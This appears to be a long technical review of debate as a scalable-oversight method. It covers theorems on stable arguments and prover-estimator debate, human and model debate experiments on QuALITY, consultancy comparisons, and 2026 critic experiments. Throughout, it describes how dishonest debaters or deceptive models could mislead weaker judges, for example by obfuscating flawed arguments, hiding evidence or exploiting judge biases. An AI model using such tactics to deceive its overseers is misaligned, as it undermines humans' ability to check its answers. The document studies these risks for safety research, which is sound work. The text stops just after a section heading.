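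Independent evidence can make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare their construction to one by the mathematician John von Neumann, who made reliable machines from unreliable parts by having several copies vote. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. If one programmer wrote all three sets of tests and misunderstood what the program was for, a broken program could pass all three. AISI warns that human judges are especially exposed to this mistake, because people's biases tend to be shared and to persist.

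AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she can offer any evidence, and a wrong interpretation ruins everything after it. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows which steps are unstable, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### An error in the first proof

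The first preprint defined stability incorrectly. Suppose Bob gives each of the three sets of tests a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is only a 2.8 percent chance that two or more sets will fail, so the conclusion is less likely to be false than any one set is to fail. But Bob can instead say that there is a 15 percent chance that exactly two sets will fail, with each pair equally likely. Each set still has a 10 percent chance of failing, but the conclusion now has a 15 percent chance of being false.

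The original definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, so it excluded coordinated errors like these. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake and joined the original three researchers on a corrected version in July 2026. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim.

The revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* looks incomplete. The main text still uses a definition based on the earlier answers, and its main theorem requires errors to halve at each level. No argument can guarantee that under the corrected definition, because Bob can always concentrate his errors where they would reverse the conclusion. The proof in the appendix uses the corrected idea, allowing errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level and giving an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* levels. With three levels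 and a ρ of 4, that is 1/256 of a point. The appendix is the safer guide to what the protocol can do, and the more favourable figures in the main text need to be restated.

### What the estimator has to compute

Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, on average over many questions. The proof that such estimates exist starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to beat the estimates by more than a chosen margin, they are adjusted to remove her advantage, and this repeats until she has none left. The number of adjustments determines the size of Bob's computation.

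Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. AISI suspects that the exponential-time step is unavoidable and lists proving or disproving this as an open problem.

According to the main theorem, the size of Bob's computation grows in proportion to *q*·2²ᵠ·*n*·*d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of levels and η is the margin. Bob may also run a copy of Alice at each step. The factor 2²ᵠ is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty, and a lemma in the appendix has a larger factor, 2³ᵠ. Bob's computation is therefore comparable to Alice's only if she splits each claim into a few parts. With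 small splits, the computation required can still be far less than in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice has to write out the whole argument.

In the proof, Bob can also adapt to Alice after she commits to a strategy. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends several training updates for Bob for each update to Alice. Because the guarantee is an average, Alice might still get away with lying on particular questions.

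### Whether this solves the problem

Barnes, who had reported obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive debate. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and said she expected a new one. The July 2026 version kept the title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

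Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on a safety case for debate, asked Barnes why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscation should change their minds significantly, since the protocol shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He wondered whether she already believed this or thought the proof that a suitable Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always considered it a completeness problem, because developers could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to recognise honest arguments that are long and delicate. She didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the examples in the 2020 report.

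Irving agreed with her original comment. He added that later scalable oversight experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and that his group wanted to run more debates between people and build question sets that test for it. Barnes said such experiments should use well-trained judges and check whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

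She thought debate might still succeed if obfuscated arguments were rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things a debater knows have a short, stable argument. She allowed that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find knowledge that has no short, stable argument, such as that of a model that learns to translate a language without any example translations and can't explain why its translation is right.

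Alternatively, a protocol might distinguish arguments in which the debaters could quickly locate a flaw from those in which they couldn't. Mathematicians can often see that a proposed lemma is wrong without checking every step, but nobody can find the factors of a huge number just by looking at it.

Barnes and Pfau agree on the theorem but disagree about how much it matters. If training can find a good enough Bob, there is somewhat less reason to fear that liars will win obfuscated debates. The protocol also improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because nobody has to identify them first. But developers want debate mainly for hard questions with true answers, and on those an honest Alice may still lose. The honest physics arguments in the 2020 report had about 30 points each before anyone had fully expanded them, and a conclusion that needs all 30 has a ρ of at least 30. Barnes's objection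 about the protocol's usefulness therefore seems right.

One of her comments no longer quite applies. She understood stability to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but the work of checking them grows so quickly that debate takes no less work than checking the whole tree.

No one yet knows how many true answers have stable arguments. Pfau proposed testing this with debates about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

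Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding any positively worded claim probable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one the judge sees, so she could exploit such a bias. Irving called this a big issue and said that protocols might be able to resist some kinds of bias, but prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem.

### Checking subclaims at random

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen describe a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. When they reach a simple claim, a person decides whether Alice's answer is correct.

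Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26 percent chance of finding a false answer, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only 2 percent. He can reject that argument as too sensitive.

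Fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory, makes this precise. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they all changed. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This total is the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 changes to reverse the conclusion, so Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, one change is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

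Bob then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, whose weights sum to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of those answers is therefore at least 1 divided by the total weight of all subclaims. This total equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the new protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate.

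It improves on the earlier protocol in several ways. The guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. He can also calculate his strategy from the structure of the argument, whereas the earlier proof showed only that good estimates exist. The calculation is easy for a majority vote but could become very large for an irregular rule with many subclaims.

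However, one debate usually misses the lie. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer at each level, so he catches a lie over *d* levels with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and about 300 debates would be enough to catch the lie 99 percent of the time. This is much less work than checking the full tree, which has 970,299 simple claims if each split has 99 parts. With a ρ of 50, however, Bob might need about 576,000 debates for the same chance of catching the lie.

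Repeating the debate also makes human mistakes matter more. The theorem treats the person's answers as correct by definition. If people instead misjudged one simple claim in a hundred at random, an honest Alice would have a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of 300 debates. Developers couldn't treat a single loss as proof of a lie. They would have to compare her loss rate with a liar's, and the difference could become too small to measure as debates get deeper.

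### What the lower bound rules out

A protocol is instance-optimal if no other protocol can do much better on any individual problem, not just the hardest ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this for its protocol by showing how much human judgement any competing method would need. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a method that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. For three levels, that is 52 questions with a ρ of 4 and 100,000 with a ρ of 50. The count includes Bob's own questions, so a developer can't get around this minimum by having Bob do the checking instead of the judge.

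This means that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can make very sensitive arguments easy to check. A developer could still look for a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. The proof also assumes that the simple claims at the bottom of the tree are all different. If they all came down to the same question, answering it once would settle all of them.

A protocol might also do better if it used knowledge of how people reach their judgements instead of only asking for their answers. Nobody has exact rules for human judgement, but the paper leaves open whether weaker knowledge would be enough, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Barnes's hope for a protocol that can tell when debaters would spot a flaw probably depends on finding such a method.

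### Training small models to play

Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which to pursue. Larger commercial models then judged the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

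Both debaters started as copies of the billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After each batch of debates, the estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and a constant estimate of 50 percent would score 0.25. Reinforcement learning updated the prover after every fifth batch. The prover received rewards for choosing subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for making arguments that led to correct answers. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original model.

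Neither debater learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's Brier scores kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed near 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar problems, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it could read the passage. Poor subclaims made the judge's verdicts less informative, so both debaters had a weaker signal to learn from.

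Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements support the simpler explanation that the prover hardly learned to play at all. They say their results don't refute the protocol, but they also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that it is structural, because they used small models and shallow debates, and their training didn't directly reward the prover for keeping its subclaims relevant.

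The experiment also departed from the theory by training the estimator on a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims. In the protocol, the estimator learns only by losing whatever the prover gains. So even a successful run would have shown little about whether the protocol's own incentives work.

The study is useful mainly as a warning that the equilibrium in the proofs may be hard to reach through ordinary training. It doesn't show how current large models would behave, and it didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation, because none of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator separately, then letting the two debaters adapt to each other, and testing hidden flaws once that training is stable.

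## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Most of the encouraging results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters have read a story and the judge, who hasn't, has to answer a question about it. These experiments test debate under an information gap and don't need long chains of reasoning.

### Long stories and verified quotations

The stories and questions come from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a dataset from a group at New York University. Most of the passages are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the plots are invented, general knowledge rarely helps. The later studies use only the hardest questions, which most people got wrong when given 45 seconds to search the story but everyone got right when they could take their time. Each question has four options, and experimenters keep the correct one and a tempting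 wrong one.

One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest side says only bounty hunters would care about the passengers' condition, and the honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story can't check that reply, but can notice if the other side doesn't refute it with a quotation.

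In the later studies, software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified only if the words match. A debater can quote a sentence out of context but can't get an invented one verified. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) limits its conclusions to settings with this kind of evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

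### Two early failures

The first tests gave judges limited access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. They recruited 194 online workers as judges and gave them 90 seconds to search the story and decide. The judges rotated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

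For about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong option tempting. On these, workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations and 71.7 percent with the arguments as well. On the other questions too, quotations helped, but adding arguments to them didn't. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments or stopped using them partway through because they found them misleading.

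The writers hadn't replied to each other, so the group tried again with counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8 percent with arguments and 72.2 percent with counter-arguments, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The arguments also had no significant effect when the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure.

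### Debates between people

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. After the opening statements, judges could comment and ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations.

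The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly chosen answer and had twice as much space. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was right. A dishonest consultant couldn't just refuse to answer questions, because refusing would reveal the lie.

Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The study did not test judges alone, but they usually started near even odds, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also began several months after the debates, with a partly different group of people, although the result held in some checks for this.

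Judges also decided sooner in debates, after an average of 2.7 rounds and having seen 3.5 percent of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8 percent in consultancies. Judges lost points for extra rounds and for confident mistakes. A judge who immediately answered 50–50 would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so on average they would have scored higher in consultancies by answering 50–50 at the start.

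When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time after its debates and 80 percent after its consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. As a consultant, it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time when they defended the wrong answer.

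### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong, and they recorded the reasons for each mistake. Most mistakes had more than one cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
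| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't answer the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge had to guess what a dishonest consultant was leaving out. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote what was left out. The researchers expect the problem in consultancy to get worse as consultants get better at hiding evidence, but they expect many of the mistakes in debates to become rarer as honest debaters improve.

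That prediction is plausible, but dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. The percentages are also rough, because they come from only about 25 mistakes in each setting.

In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded the judge. A simple fix would be to require another round in both cases. Judges also varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Overconfidence may be harder to fix. Judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. Bowman, who worked on the study, found it both reassuring and worrying that months of practice and discussion had got judges to 84 percent accuracy but no further.

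### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues tried again with stronger AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive, a method called best-of-16 sampling. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument, and consultants had 300 words so the judge read the same total amount. For the main comparison, they trained 30 human judges, kept 21 and collected 953 judgements, with 47 questions per judge. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge.

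| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The estimate for people who read the full story comes from earlier tests on QuALITY. Human judges were also cautious after debates. When the researchers discarded verdicts in which a judge was less than 75 percent sure, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those.

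The study then tested whether more persuasive debaters help the judge or mislead it. The researchers made 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of sampling and revision, and had them compete in a tournament. All of them were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, because extra persuasiveness helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

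This is some of the best evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues don't know whether the result would hold for deceptive ones. Early on, their debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions and choose plausible wrong answers to make this less common.

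### Why the results changed after 2022

Later results suggest that length and interaction explain little of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, judges read one or two prepared statements from each side, while in 2023 they could ask questions and continue the debate, though the average debate had fewer than three rounds. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse in longer debates. Both findings come from debates between AI systems, so people may still benefit more from a long exchange with a skilled human debater.

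The judge's access to the story probably matters more. Workers in the one-turn study could search the text and were right about two-thirds of the time without help. The judges in 2023 started with almost no information, so debaters had much more to tell them.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the relevant quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge who has neither does better with two experts than with one. A negative result in the first study is therefore compatible with a positive result in the second. Quotations helped judges in both studies, so the 2022 results may help explain the later ones.

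### How much of the gain comes from the quotations

Khan and colleagues tested how quotations and arguments affect the judge's accuracy, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. In one version the debaters could only quote the story, in another they could only argue, and in a third they could do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. They still included arguments in their main experiments because debates with arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how developers would use debate.

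Arnesen and colleagues measured the effect of each part of debate in another way. Their retrained GPT-4-Turbo judge answered 433 questions about stories it couldn't see.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

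Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, but seven of those points didn't require either side to answer the other. The other two may not come from refutation either, since one-round debates, in which nobody can reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that those two points may come from training, because a model that trains against an opponent has less to gain from repetition and unsupported claims.

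So on QuALITY, debate helps mainly because two sides with opposing interests show the judge more of the relevant evidence. The choice of passages seems to matter more than the amount, since consultants in the 2023 study revealed more of the story than debaters did, yet their judges made more mistakes. This benefit is useful, but it doesn't show that a judge can follow a dispute about reasoning, which the theory of debate requires. A neutral search tool that found the same passages might help just as much. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a paper on training debaters, says that hiding the text forces the judge to rely solely on the quality of the arguments. The experiment with quotations alone suggests otherwise, at least when debaters can quote.

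A judge who can read the story needs little help. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5 percent of the time with the full text and about 76 percent after a debate, so giving the judge the text is better when it is available. In the 2022 experiments, people who could search the story gained nothing from the arguments.

This also limits how long a debate about a QuALITY story can usefully last. Bowman points out that if the debaters keep quoting from the story, the judge will eventually have read all of it and can ignore the argument. His group therefore wrote a set of graduate-level science questions that people outside the field usually get wrong even with internet access.

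### Whether consultancy is too weak a comparison

The experimenters assign consultants their answers at random, so half the consultants have to lie. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objected that this is a poor way to use an AI system. He proposed letting the AI choose which answer to defend and rewarding it for convincing the judge. If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, an AI trained to maximize this reward will choose the truth. After this training, the user can take the AI's chosen answer as final.

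Roger argued that open consultancy could even beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose judges prefer the true side of an argument only 55 percent of the time, for reasons the AI can't predict. Debate then gets the right answer 55 percent of the time. But in open consultancy, an AI that knows the true answer has slightly better odds would choose it every time, so the user would always get the right answer. Roger gave a 70 percent chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the AI by reinforcement learning.

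Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 study, replied that random assignment makes the protocols easier to compare, because a judge can't score well just by agreeing with the AI, and that starting from even odds shows how much the judge learns from each protocol. He also argued that debate can benefit from letting the AI choose its answer, because debate training rewards the opening answer too. He therefore thought the fair comparison was between open consultancy and open debate. Roger accepted the point about training and agreed that ordinary consultancy is useful for working out how to improve debate.

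Another reply questioned whether the truth is more convincing when nobody argues against it. A layperson who heard only one plausible proof, either that the square root of three is rational or that it is irrational, could accept it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but believed that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter.

The objection is right that beating consultancy doesn't show that debate is the best way to use an untrusted expert. But random assignment isn't unfair in itself, because every debate also has someone defending the wrong answer. A credulous judge distorts the comparison more. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the 2024 study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. If a judge agrees with 90 of 100 consultants, 50 of them honest, it can reject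 at most ten lies, so its accuracy can't exceed 60 percent. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael also called this judge too easy for consultants to exploit.

Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge therefore probably reflects the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. With human judges, the lead was ten points in both the 2023 and 2024 studies, which is better evidence that an opponent makes it harder to hide part of a story. Debate's gain over a judge with no help is larger, at 28 points with human judges, but on QuALITY that baseline is also weak because the judge has no evidence. Against the stronger baselines of quotations alone and double consultancy, the gain is small or even negative.

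### Later models

Debate also had an advantage on hidden stories in other experiments with models of the same generation. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy with much smaller debaters and a less credulous judge, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate also generally beat the judge alone. These experiments date from 2024, so they don't show how large the advantage would be with today's much stronger models.

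Repeating these experiments now would require some changes. The stories have long been available online, and Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge might already know them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48 percent without help, which suggests that it didn't remember enough to answer, but researchers would have to check each new judge. Current debaters might also find dishonest strategies that GPT-4-Turbo and the student debaters missed. Carro and colleagues would like the debater's advantage over the judge to combine reasoning, creativity and knowledge, rather than consist only of access to a text.

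A larger body of evidence would also make the test more realistic. A model can read a 5,000-word story in full, so there is little practical reason to make it rely on quotations. But a human judge couldn't read all the evidence in a dispute over thousands of scientific papers. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work at that scale, and note that models may also rely on knowledge from their training that they can't easily cite.

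## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but is weaker

A developer can close an information gap by giving the judge the missing text, but can't close a capability gap this way. Someone checking a long program by a much better programmer can read every line and still miss the bug. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. To supervise such systems, debate has to help judges who can see the whole problem and still can't solve it. The gains that Khan and colleagues measured when the story was hidden from the judge are weak evidence that it can.

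### Nine sets of questions in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared protocols on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, everyone saw the same text: exam questions on many subjects, questions about common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles, school mathematics and very difficult science questions. The ninth set combined text with images.

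Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, all now old. The study used six protocols. In two, the judge answered alone, with or without the article. In another two, the experimenters assigned the positions, and the judge either questioned a consultant or read a three-round debate. The last two were open consultancy and open debate.

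With assigned positions, debate beat consultancy on the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Earlier work had shown debate beating consultancy only on QuALITY. Debate compared less favorably with the judge answering alone, and on the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
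| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so it wasn't a weaker judge. The relevant results are therefore those for the two judges in between, and they suggest that debate has a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because the study made many comparisons and p = 0.037 is only just below the usual threshold. On the questions with images, debate and the judge alone didn't differ significantly either.

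The judges may have lacked practice. Developers train and select models to answer questions directly, and a model rarely has to decide who won an argument. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a little training in judging debates might be enough for judges to do better with a debate than without one. They also found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspect that the weaker judges replaced the debaters' reasoning with their own, which was worse.

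*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots of this kind of test with human judges. People who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The NYU group ended the project early, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

### When the AI picks its own side

In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding a model for convincing them would therefore reinforce its existing mistakes.

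Judges in open debate were much better than those in open consultancy at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at recognising when it had chosen correctly. Even a slight loss on the right answers matters because there were so many of them. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84 times in 100. If judges did five percentage points worse on those right answers, they would lose about four correct verdicts. To make up for this, they would have to catch about four more of the 16 wrong answers, an improvement of 26 percentage points. On these questions, open debate was about as accurate overall as open consultancy with the strongest judge, and less accurate with weaker ones.

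Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate for training, because that is when the judge most needs to notice the stronger model's errors. This is reasonable if rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one. A user who only wants the most accurate answer would have little reason to add an opposing debater.

They also tested whether stronger debaters lead to better verdicts, using one-round debates between models of different strengths. Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. But most of this improvement came from questions about an article hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, neither its accuracy nor the honest side's advantage rose clearly with the debaters' strength.

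### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to the problem in May 2026 with newer models and harder tasks. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and explains why, and it may agree with the proposer. Both then speak in two rounds before a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also saw solutions that the proposer defended without a critic, as in open consultancy.

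The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution has to pass hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, which penalises this. For one type of verdict, such as "wrong", the F1 score is

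F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts. The F1 score for "wrong" verdicts is twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "right" verdicts. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75 percent accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 85 percent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

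Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
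| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers than it did in consultancy, and it did not reject more right ones. The overall error rate fell by 7 to 11 points.

These judges also made fewer errors than when they saw only the problem and the proposed answer. Error rates fell from 24.2 to 8.3 percent for Gemini, from 37.0 to 19.3 percent for Claude and from 21.7 to 12.1 percent for the larger Qwen judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had asked for evidence of a clear gain over a judge working without help, and these results come close to providing it.

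The Claude judge made a different kind of mistake when it had only the answer to go on, rejecting correct answers in 21 percent of all verdicts. The critic's opening statement almost eliminated these rejections, but the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 16.0 to 19.2 percent. So the critic made this judge more likely to accept a stronger proposer's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

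The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen judge scored higher in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

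Models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them. The five debaters solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but judged 76 to 91 percent of the proposed solutions correctly. This gap is a reason to expect a critic to help every judge.

But a judge gains nothing from a critic that is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge was already about as good at this as the critic. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better, and the judge's score after reading the criticism came within three points of the critic's.

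Elasky and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the larger Qwen model's transcripts to a judge of the same size as the debaters. This judge's macro-F1 was 0.81 in consultancy, versus 0.69 for the smaller judge. In debate, both judges scored about 0.84. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer statistically significant. The critic seems to raise a weaker judge's performance to roughly the critic's own level, and a stronger judge starts closer to that level.

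If the judge's verdicts are about as good as the critic's, a developer could use the critic's instead. The reason to keep the judge is that a critic might lie, or learn to lie during training. But these critics were not assigned falsehoods to defend or trained to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a critic that is trying to help, but it doesn't test how well the judge would resist a deceptive one.

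### The judge has to check the criticism

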